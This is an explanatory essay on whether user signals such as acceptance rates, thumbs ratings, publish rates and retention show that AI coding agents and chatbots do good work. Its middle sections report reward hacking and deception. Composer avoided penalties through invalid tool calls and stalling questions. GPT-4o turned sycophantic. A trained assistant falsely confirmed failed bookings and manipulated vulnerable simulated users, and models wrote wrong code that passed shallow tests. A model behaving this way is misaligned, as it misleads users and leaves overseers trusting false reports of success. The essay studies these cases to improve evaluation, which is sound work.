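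The students checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the untrained model's. They spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so the students found it harder to read and relied more on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its fault was easy to find.

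Few students took part, and the programming result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). A parallel experiment tested reading comprehension with 35 other evaluators. Approval rose by less than in programming (6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward), but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by more (about 24 points). The model is also tiny by current standards, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current models.

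In the programming half of the experiment, the reward came from an automated test that was too shallow. No human gave it, though the experiment is often described as showing the danger of training on human approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, performance improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The result is therefore evidence against any shallow check, whether by a person or a program. The bicycle shop's owner, who booked one test appointment, checked the software less thoroughly than the automated test did.

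The students caught about 70% of the wrong programs before the training and 52% after it. Both rates are below the threshold in the earlier example of two agents, where publish rate favoured the better agent only if users caught more than 80% of hidden failures. The comparison is loose. Competition problems are harder to judge than most websites, but the students could read code, knew that any program might be wrong and had a financial reason to find out.

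### Preferences and performance

Users' choices can be misleading even when no model has trained on them. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 programmers, most of them students, solved short tasks for 35 minutes. Some worked without AI and took an average of 400 seconds per task. The others had one of several models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The table shows averages for three families of models. The times combine both forms of assistance, and the acceptance rates cover code completion only.

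| Model family | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% |

A company that chose by acceptance rate would correctly pick GPT-3.5. If it were choosing between only the two CodeLlama models, it would pick the smaller one, which saved no time. Programmers also rated the larger model as less helpful. Some complained that its completions ignored the rest of their code, and in chat it took about ten seconds to answer, compared with five for the others.

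The evidence for this reversal is suggestive at best. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models (p = 0.19) and the larger model's time saving over no assistance (p = 0.12) could both be chance. There is firmer evidence that chat users finished tasks faster with the larger CodeLlama than with the smaller, by 22.8%, although they did not copy its code more often. Mozannar and colleagues can show that preference and performance sometimes diverge, but they tested too few models to show how often.

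The study also measured whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. The larger CodeLlama's suggestions were retained more often than the smaller one's, and the larger model also saved more time. This suggests that edit retention is a better signal than acceptance, at least for people who continue to work on the code themselves.

Programmers can even be wrong about how long their own work took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used Cursor with Claude models. They estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19%.

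The developers' mistake about speed matters because programmers often pay for a coding agent to save time. If they cannot tell whether it does, a renewed subscription is weak evidence that it saves them time. But the trial does not suggest that these developers overlooked bugs, and other people reviewed their code before it went into the project.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. The follow-up does not compare perceived and measured speed again, so it does not show whether developers have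 become better at judging how AI affects their speed.

The participants' refusal to work without AI is also a revealed preference. Defenders of commercial signals could fairly point out that people turned down paid work of their own choosing to avoid working without it. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Less effort is a real benefit to users even when it saves no time, but a company can learn little from that benefit about whether the code works.

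Self-reported gains have meanwhile grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026), which ran the survey, examined the seven respondents who gave the highest estimates of value. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have learned to correct for a bias or may have overcorrected.

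### What an audit of published apps would measure

All of this evidence is indirect, because Replit's figures cover newly built features and the experiments studied programmers. A direct study would take a random sample of users' published apps and measure what share failed an independent functional audit. The auditors would ask each owner what the app is for, since the original prompt may leave out essentials such as how long a repair takes. They would then test the app with realistic data, several accounts and simultaneous requests, and grade each failure by how much harm it could do.

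The failure rate of published apps would show how much trouble reaches the public, but not whether users can detect it. For that, the auditors would also need to examine apps that looked finished and that their owners did not publish. Suppose 30% of all finished-looking apps had hidden failures. If 30% of the published ones did too, the owners' decisions would have filtered out nothing. If only 10% of the published ones did, then the ratio between the publish rates of working apps and apps with hidden failures would be

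(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 3.9.

Owners would be almost four times as likely to publish a working app as a broken one, so publish rate would be fairly informative about correctness. The study should calculate this ratio separately for owners who read code and those who don't, and for faults that appear in a preview and those that appear only once real customers use the app.

Replit already has a tool that could do much of the testing of whether apps work. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), a project of Replit, Georgian AI Lab and Carnegie Mellon University, is a benchmark for apps built by prompting. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, each task begins with a plain-English description drawn from an anonymised Replit project. The agent being tested builds the whole app and decides how to structure it. A fixed script would not be able to find the buttons,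 so an evaluating agent explores the app in a browser and checks it against a list of things the app should do.

ViBench measures how often agents build working software, but it doesn't involve users. Its evaluating agent could also test apps that people have published, which Replit can identify. The evaluator would need a description of each app to test against, and a person would have to check a sample of its verdicts because it could miss the same faults as the agent that built the app.

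Such an audit would be most useful if it compared apps from two versions of an agent that had already been A/B tested. If, in test after test, the version with the higher publish rate also had fewer failures among its published apps, the company could trust publish rate much more. Auditing about 50 published apps from each version would usually be enough to detect a gap as wide as in the two-agent example, where 14% of one agent's published apps and 38% of the other's had hidden failures. To distinguish 20% from 25%, the company would need about 1,100 from each.

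## What models learned when user behaviour became their reward

Training a model on users' reactions could make hidden failures more common, because hiding a problem may bring more reward than solving it. Several companies have described what their models learned from this kind of training, beginning with code completion.

### Short suggestions and padded ones

GitHub tuned the original Copilot to maximise acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. For example, a model that suggested only closing brackets would have a very high acceptance rate, because they are nearly always right, but each suggestion would save developers only one keystroke. Developers told GitHub that the metric did not match their needs, and the company began to also optimise other measures, including the number of characters that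 developers accept and keep.

A model can score better on accepted characters by padding its completions. When GitHub trained a newer completion model by reinforcement learning, an early version wrote overlong completions full of comments, the notes in code that a computer ignores. Measured by accepted characters, this would have looked like an improvement. GitHub calls it reward hacking and added penalties for unnecessary comments. The reward was meant to capture quality, relevance and helpfulness, and GitHub does not say which part of it favoured length, so the padding may have had nothing to do with developers' behaviour.

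With the finished model, accepted and retained characters rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Suggestions also appeared with 35% less delay, which probably explains part of both gains, since a developer can only accept a suggestion that appears before the next keystroke.

### Characters per opportunity

Codeium, a competitor of Copilot, proposed a metric that it said nobody could game. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, a post for the company, calls it characters per opportunity. An opportunity is any action in the editor, such as typing a character, after which the tool could suggest something. The formula is

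characters per opportunity = attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token.

The attempt rate is the share of opportunities where the tool tries to produce a suggestion, and the feedback rate is the share of those attempts whose suggestion reaches the developer in time.

Suppose there are 1,000 opportunities. The tool makes 980 attempts, 400 suggestions reach the developer, and the developer accepts 80. If each accepted suggestion has four tokens of four characters each, that is 1,280 accepted characters, or 1.28 per opportunity. (Codeium reported 1.27 for its own tool.) The numbers of attempts, suggestions and tokens cancel when the five factors are multiplied, so the metric is accepted characters divided by opportunities.

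This fixes the problem with acceptance rate. If the tool showed only its 40 safest suggestions and the developer accepted 30, the acceptance rate would rise from 20% to 75%, but characters per opportunity would fall to 0.48. The metric also penalises delay. When Codeium tested a model with 60% more weights, acceptance rose by several percentage points, but so many suggestions came too late that the overall score fell until engineers made the model faster.

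Codeium could substantially raise the score by padding its suggestions, although Nick argues that it could not do so by cutting corners. If each of the 80 accepted suggestions included an eight-character comment such as "// total", the score would rise by half, from 1.28 to 1.92. Developers would have to reject a third of the suggestions they now accept to cancel that gain. Deleting the comments afterwards would not lower the score, because Codeium deliberately excludes later edits from this metric. Nick's examples of gaming all involve tools that suggest too little or too late, not tools that write too much.

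Codeium's second metric, the percentage of newly committed code that came from the assistant, would count comments only if developers left them in. Neither metric depends on whether the code works.

Nick also accepts a somewhat lower score in exchange for a much higher acceptance rate, because developers enjoy pressing Tab and judge the tool by how often they can do so. The post calls this "perceived value" and distinguishes it from the "real value" that characters per opportunity is supposed to measure.

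### What Cursor Tab learned to leave out

Cursor's completion model, Tab, learned directly from acceptances. Under its simplified reward, showing a suggestion pays only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. That threshold is a choice by Cursor and not a discovery about developers. For any threshold *t*, a company can set the rewards at 1 − *t* and −*t*, so that a suggestion with acceptance probability *p* earns on average

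*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*.

A company that wanted a quieter tool could set *t* at 0.4 and use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4.

This simple version has the same flaw as acceptance rate. A bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance earns 0.70 on average, while a whole function with a 50% chance earns 0.25. Cursor's real reward also depends on a suggestion's size, which should raise the function's reward but could again reward padding. Cursor has not published that part of the reward or reported any padding.

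Jackson and colleagues used a policy gradient method, in which the model varies its suggestions at random and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the version being trained, so Cursor had to release each new version to users before the next training step. With more than 400 million requests a day, each step took one and a half to two hours.

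The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The table shows the same calculation for three 2025 releases of Copilot's next-edit model, which predicts a developer's next change to existing code. Each row compares a new model with the one it replaced.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
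|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release gave developers noticeably more suggestions they wanted. The others mainly withheld suggestions they did not want, which is still useful. If developers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old Tab, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. Someone who saw only the 28% rise in the acceptance rate would think Tab had become much better at writing code.

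The Copilot models achieved much the same without user behaviour in their reward. GitHub used a language model's grades instead, and added examples in which the right action was to suggest nothing. Nearly thirty candidates failed in A/B tests to replace the May model before the November one succeeded. The two companies' products and starting points differ too much to show which method is better, but a company evidently doesn't need to train on acceptances to get a more restrained model.

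### How Composer avoided bad rewards

SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, after Cursor had published its accounts of this training. The product is now called Grok Build but keeps Cursor's agent harness, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

Each five-hour cycle of Composer's live training draws on billions of tokens from users' sessions. Jackson and colleagues explain that the rewards are noisy, so each step needs a large batch. Training on data from an older version of the model would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

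This loop produced Composer 1.5's small gains in the A/B test, but it also taught Composer two ways of avoiding bad rewards.

One case involved invalid tool calls. Composer reads files and runs commands by calling tools, and an invalid call fails. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose that satisfying the user earns a reward of 1 and disappointing the user earns −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, while a discarded attempt contributes 0. Training probably made the other responses to hard tasks less likely, so invalid calls took up a growing share without needing any reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

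The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write, so it began asking questions when an edit looked risky. Tab's reward deliberately gives 0 for making no suggestion, because nobody asked for one. But a Composer user has asked for a change, and unpenalized questions let the model put off the work indefinitely.

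Some questions are worth asking, but Cursor found that its reward never gave the model a reason to make an edit instead of asking another question. The share of responses containing edits fell, and it would have collapsed if Cursor's staff had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Cursor responds to worries about such exploits by arguing that real users are less forgiving than a simulation, so each attempt at cheating "essentially becomes a bug report". Both of these exploits should have annoyed users. But Cursor discovered the questions from a chart of editing rates, and it does not say how it discovered the broken calls. Any annoyance Cursor recorded was not enough to stop the training from favouring either behaviour.

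So Cursor's answer holds when users notice a failure soon enough and react in a way that lowers the reward. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and the double-booking fault would not appear in that time. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete outcome. That may be true of programmers who inspect the outcome, but the shop owner judges the site by whether it looks finished.

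Reward hacking also occurs when user behaviour isn't part of the reward. Cursor created 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working project, Composer has to rebuild it, and the project's tests determine the reward. Composer 2.5 found unexpected ways around these tasks.

### Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

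OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training can switch suddenly from favouring honesty to favouring flattery as thumbs ratings gain weight in the reward. Suppose the primary signal rates an honest answer two points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal rates the flattering answer three points higher. If thumbs make up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 1.8 to 0.3. At 40% the two are tied at 1.2, and with any more weight on thumbs, training favours flattery. Several changes that each shift the balance slightly could therefore pass when tested separately but fail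 when combined.

Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed datasets, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

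The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared, because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had used as a reward in training. Keeping a measure out of training helps only if the measure is independent of the reward, and a model that had learned to collect thumbs-ups in training would collect them in the test too. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which were not part of that reward, but people who enjoy flattery may choose it there as well.

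Users did help expose the problem after release. OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and feedback for two days, and it thanked the people who had spoken up. This partly supports Cursor's argument, although flattery is visible to anyone who reads the reply, and people's written comments about the model were apparently more useful than their ratings. OpenAI has since decided that behaviour problems such as deception can block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

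It is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison with a model trained without that reward. Later research disagrees about where sycophancy comes from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that when flawed human feedback biases a reward towards agreement, the size and direction of the bias predict which way the model's behaviour will shift. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined fully open models at every saved stage of training and found that sycophancy arose mainly before preference training, when the models learned from ordinary text and example answers.

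These findings can be reconciled, since a tendency can start in one training stage and grow in another. The second study also does not test what OpenAI did, because open training pipelines use fixed preference datasets rather than live ratings from the model's own users. The older evidence is mixed too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one team found sycophancy in models without preference training, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. The GPT-4o episode shows at most that a sycophantic model can pass an A/B test, whatever the cause of its sycophancy.

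### Training for hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cleaner experiment at Meta, with three versions of a model that differed only in how much user reactions counted. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply. Meta trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the researchers raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% in the training data.

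Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained for hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight for predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

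| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Meta's two models trained for hearts learned to say goodbye. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye each time. Both models also asked too few questions, ending their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline, whereas Composer's reward had led to too many.

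The added goodbyes probably earned few real hearts. Per million replies, the model with the highest weight produced "bye" about 21,000 more times than the baseline and received about 280 more hearts. If replies with "bye" still earned hearts at twice the usual rate of 0.1%, the additional goodbyes would explain only about 20 of the 280. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the most visible change. Training raised the predicted number of hearts, and the predictor seems to have overestimated how much goodbyes increased the real number.

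The evidence for the smaller increase, 9.7%, is also weaker than it looks. Han and colleagues report p = 0.034, but the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned users rather than individual prompts to each version, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. This is less of a concern for the 28% increase because it is larger.

Han and colleagues classify the middle version as free of visible reward hacking because its goodbyes did not become repetitive, even though they were nearly three times as common as before. They suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that more hearts could not make up for an unhelpful reply. When Meta later built its chat characters, it kept predicted reactions out of the reinforcement learning reward.

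More important for software, the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone. A similar reward for an app builder might well make the message announcing a finished booking site warmer, but nobody should expect it to make a faulty booking system work.

### Different behaviour for different users

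These measures are all averages, so a model can treat some users badly without changing them much. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user ratings would lead to this. They used simulated users in four settings where they expected trouble: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics.

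Williams and colleagues started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. After each round, they made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They used KTO, the training method that Span-KTO adapts, but applied it repeatedly, whereas the Qwen team trained once on old records.

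The booking setting resembles the bicycle shop's problem. A user asks for a flight, the assistant calls a booking tool, and the tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded. At other times it continued without mentioning the error, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

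In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning these users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A reviewer who read 50 conversations chosen at random would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a gameable user.

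Standard tests were not much better at detecting the problem. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead.

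The experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens in real products. No real people took part, and gameable users were explicitly described as gullible or overdependent, although the effect persisted in a version without those explicit descriptions. The conversations lasted one or two turns. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small compared with current models.

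The ability to tell users apart is the part most likely to carry over to coding agents. An app builder's users reveal in their first message whether they can program. A shop owner asks for "a page where people book repairs", while a programmer specifies a database constraint. On a platform like Lovable, most users can't check the code. A model trained on the satisfaction of both kinds of user could get the most reward by writing careful code for the programmer and attractive pages for the shop owner. There is no published evidence that any coding agent has learned to do this.

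### What exposed each exploit

User metrics did little to reveal the behaviours that companies and researchers have reported, and several of those metrics were improving at the time.

| Behaviour | The metric at the time | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Short, simple suggestions (Copilot) | Acceptance rate was the target | Developers' comments |
| Padding with comments (Copilot) | Not reported | Not reported |
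| Broken tool calls (Composer) | Failures escaped the penalty | Not reported |
| Questions in place of edits (Composer) | Unwritten code escaped the penalty | Monitoring of the editing rate |
| Flattery (GPT-4o) | The A/B test looked positive | Expert testers' doubts, then reactions after release |
| Needless goodbyes (Meta AI) | Hearts rose by 28% | Reading replies and counting "bye" |
| False booking confirmations (Williams and colleagues) | Simulated ratings rose | Access to the hidden tool calls |

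Most of these behaviours are visible in the model's output, where comments, questions or goodbyes can be counted. Hidden failures are harder to count because no particular word marks them. In the journal app that DAPLab studied, a failed request produced a stock sentence that looked like a real summary. If an agent learned to replace error messages with plausible content, users would complain less, keep more of its edits and publish sooner, and some would pay before discovering the failure. Wen and colleagues observed something similar when a model rewarded on simple tests learned to write wrong programs that passed the tests people tried.

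In Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. If users had complained in a fifth of their replies, as the engineers in the Qwen study did, that would mean about six fewer complaints per thousand replies. Composer could have achieved this by fixing six faults that users would have noticed or by making six faults harder to notice. The first is more likely when the users are professional programmers who read the code, but either would produce the same figure.

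The known exploits are also a biased sample, since they include only those that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Williams and colleagues knew that every confirmed booking was false because they had programmed the booking tool to fail. A company has no such knowledge about its live sessions, so to find the equivalent in a coding agent, it would have to test the software produced in sessions where the user seemed satisfied.

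## Whether retention over months corrects what early signals miss

Defenders of commercial signals respond to exploits like these by proposing to measure over a longer period. An agent can win a thumbs-up with flattery or an early payment with an attractive preview, but its users then have to use the software. If bad software drives people away, retention after six months or a year should reflect problems that an hour of reactions did not. Lovable's finding that users who get stuck early are more likely to leave fits this argument, although getting stuck is a failure that users can see.

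Recommender system developers began with quick signals such as clicks, found them misleading, and have spent more than a decade adding slower ones.

### From clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube at first recommended videos based on how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compares this to recommending a television show because many people briefly flipped to it. A viewer looking for tennis highlights could click on a promising title, find someone in a bedroom talking about the match, and try the next video, but the click still counted in the first video's favour.

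In March 2012, according to Businessworld, YouTube switched to ranking videos by watch time. YouTube reports that views immediately fell by 20%, so the change would have failed a test judged on clicks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review based on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that retention rose in the long run, but the YouTube account it cites gives no figure for retention.

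Watch time also counts hours that viewers don't value. Cristos Goodrow, who helped build the system, admits he has stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. To correct for this, YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few viewers answer, so a model predicts the ratings the others would give. According to Arab News, a later update was meant to prevent the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired viewing. Critics doubt how much has changed, and the Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement above people's well-being.

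Even a sincere five-star rating does not show that a video is accurate. YouTube's example is a viewer who is very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Rather than wait for such viewers to find out that they were wrong, YouTube hired people to assess accuracy, trained a model on their judgments, and lets those judgments overrule satisfaction. The owner of the double-booking site is likewise satisfied because they do not know about the fault.

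### Effects that take months to appear

Long experiments provide the defenders' best evidence. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured what users learn from the ads beside its search results. A short test may suggest that more ads bring in more money, but over several months users learn whether the ads are worth their attention and become more or less willing to click on them.

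This learning is hard to separate from the immediate effect of seeing more ads, so Google shows one group extra ads for about three months, then shows that group and the control group identical pages. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the first group learned. This method gives no result until the three months are over, so Google also picks a new random group each day and shows it the extra ads for that day only. The new group and the long-exposed group see the same pages that day, so the difference in clicking between them reflects months of experience.

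What users learned depended on the quality of the ads they had seen before. Google cut the number of ads on phones by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) also describes a model, built from the long studies, that predicts long-term effects from early measurements. A coding company could similarly run a few slow experiments to learn which fast signals to trust. But each study supplied only one data point, and Google found changes to a page's design much harder to predict than changes to its ads, which is a problem for app builders because a more attractive design is the change most likely to make early signals misleading.

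In a longer experiment, the internet radio service Pandora assigned almost 35 million listeners to different numbers of ads and kept the assignments fixed for 21 months (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1%. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months before levelling off at about three times its size in the first month.

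Goli and colleagues attribute 82% of the lost listening to people who tuned in on fewer days or stopped altogether, and only 18% to shorter listening on the days people tuned in. Measuring only the length of each day's listening would have missed most of the harm, as defenders of retention would predict.

Pandora's listeners were more likely to buy its $4.99-a-month ad-free subscription if they heard more ads. Making the free product worse therefore raised the number of paying users while driving others away. A company that tracked only payments would have counted the change as an improvement.

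Cunningham and colleagues report two further cases in which the early result had the wrong sign. In one, Facebook switched off, for a random group of users and for two years, some of the rules that demote clickbait and similar material. In the other, YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook weakens its quality rules | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
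| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than without the change after three months |
| Pandora plays more ads | A small drop in listening after one month | A drop three times as large after 12 to 15 months |

All three cases support the claim that measuring over a longer period can correct what a short measurement misses. In each of them, though, users experience the fault repeatedly, which is not true of the booking site. A Pandora listener hears every extra ad, yet the response still took more than a year to settle. The bicycle shop's owner builds one site and may never see two customers claim the same slot.

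A year is also far too long to wait to evaluate one version of Composer, since Cursor can release a new one several times a day. Facebook's method would work better for a component that lasts, such as Lovable's library of guidance. Lovable could withhold the library from a small group of users for a year while the model changed for everyone.

### What people stay for and what they say they want

Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In Twitter's internal tests, engagement ranking also increased the time people spent there.

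In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether Twitter's ranking algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see more like it.

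Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose (by 0.06 standard deviations), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection (by 0.18). The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and it made readers feel worse about that side.

One prediction that Milli and colleagues registered in advance bears on the defenders' argument. Because platforms choose algorithms that bring users back, the researchers expected people to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious after reading tweets the algorithm selected. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, by 0.27, and somewhat sadder and more anxious. Selecting for return visits had not removed content that upset people and that they said they did not want.

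This is evidence that one part of the service is at fault, not that the service harms its users overall, since people liked the whole selection slightly more. The audit covered a single moment for each person, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in general. Stated preferences are also an imperfect target. When Milli and colleagues ranked the tweets by what each person wanted to see, hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study in which young American adults designed news feeds around stated values, recommends ranking by stated preferences as a complement to engagement.

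Asking users works technically, but few answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and users click an answer fewer than 2% of the times they see it, which yields less than one answer per 10,000 views. Li and colleagues gave these answers their own part of the ranking model so that the far more plentiful clicks and viewing times would not outweigh them.

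In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, watch time by about half a percent, and the company's seven-day retention measure by 0.04%. So satisfaction and commercial success do not have to conflict. But the model had trained on the same question the test used to measure satisfaction, and a week is too short to show what happens over months.

Other recent work looks for early behaviour that predicts retention instead of training on retention directly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), from Pinterest, describes return visits as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation. Only about 4% of the barely active users it studied became regular ones. Several shallow signals changed from positive to negative predictors once the analysis accounted for how much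 each person had seen, but saving an item remained a positive predictor. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test of a system trained to encourage return visits to content, with around 12 million Pinterest users in each group. Clicks on revisited content rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%, and the gain was larger over seven days than on the same day.

Edit retention is probably the closest equivalent for coding agents of saving an item, since keeping code is more deliberate than accepting it. Neither Pinterest study measured whether the people who returned were better off.

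### A user who stays longer and gains less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model mathematically how people can spend more time on something that does them less good. In their analogy, a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips may conclude that the guests want more, when some of them wish the host would take the bowl away.

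In the model, a person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only the reflective side's preferences count as the person's welfare. The person looks at one item after another:

- Each item has an average value of *v* to the reflective side for as long as its interest lasts. After each item, the interest continues with probability *q*.
- Each item also costs *W*, the value of what the person could have done instead.
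- With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the person goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stop.

The person therefore looks at 1/(1 − *q*) items on average while still interested, and then at another *p*/(1 − *p*) out of impulse. The expected length of a visit, *T*, and its expected net value, *S*, are

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

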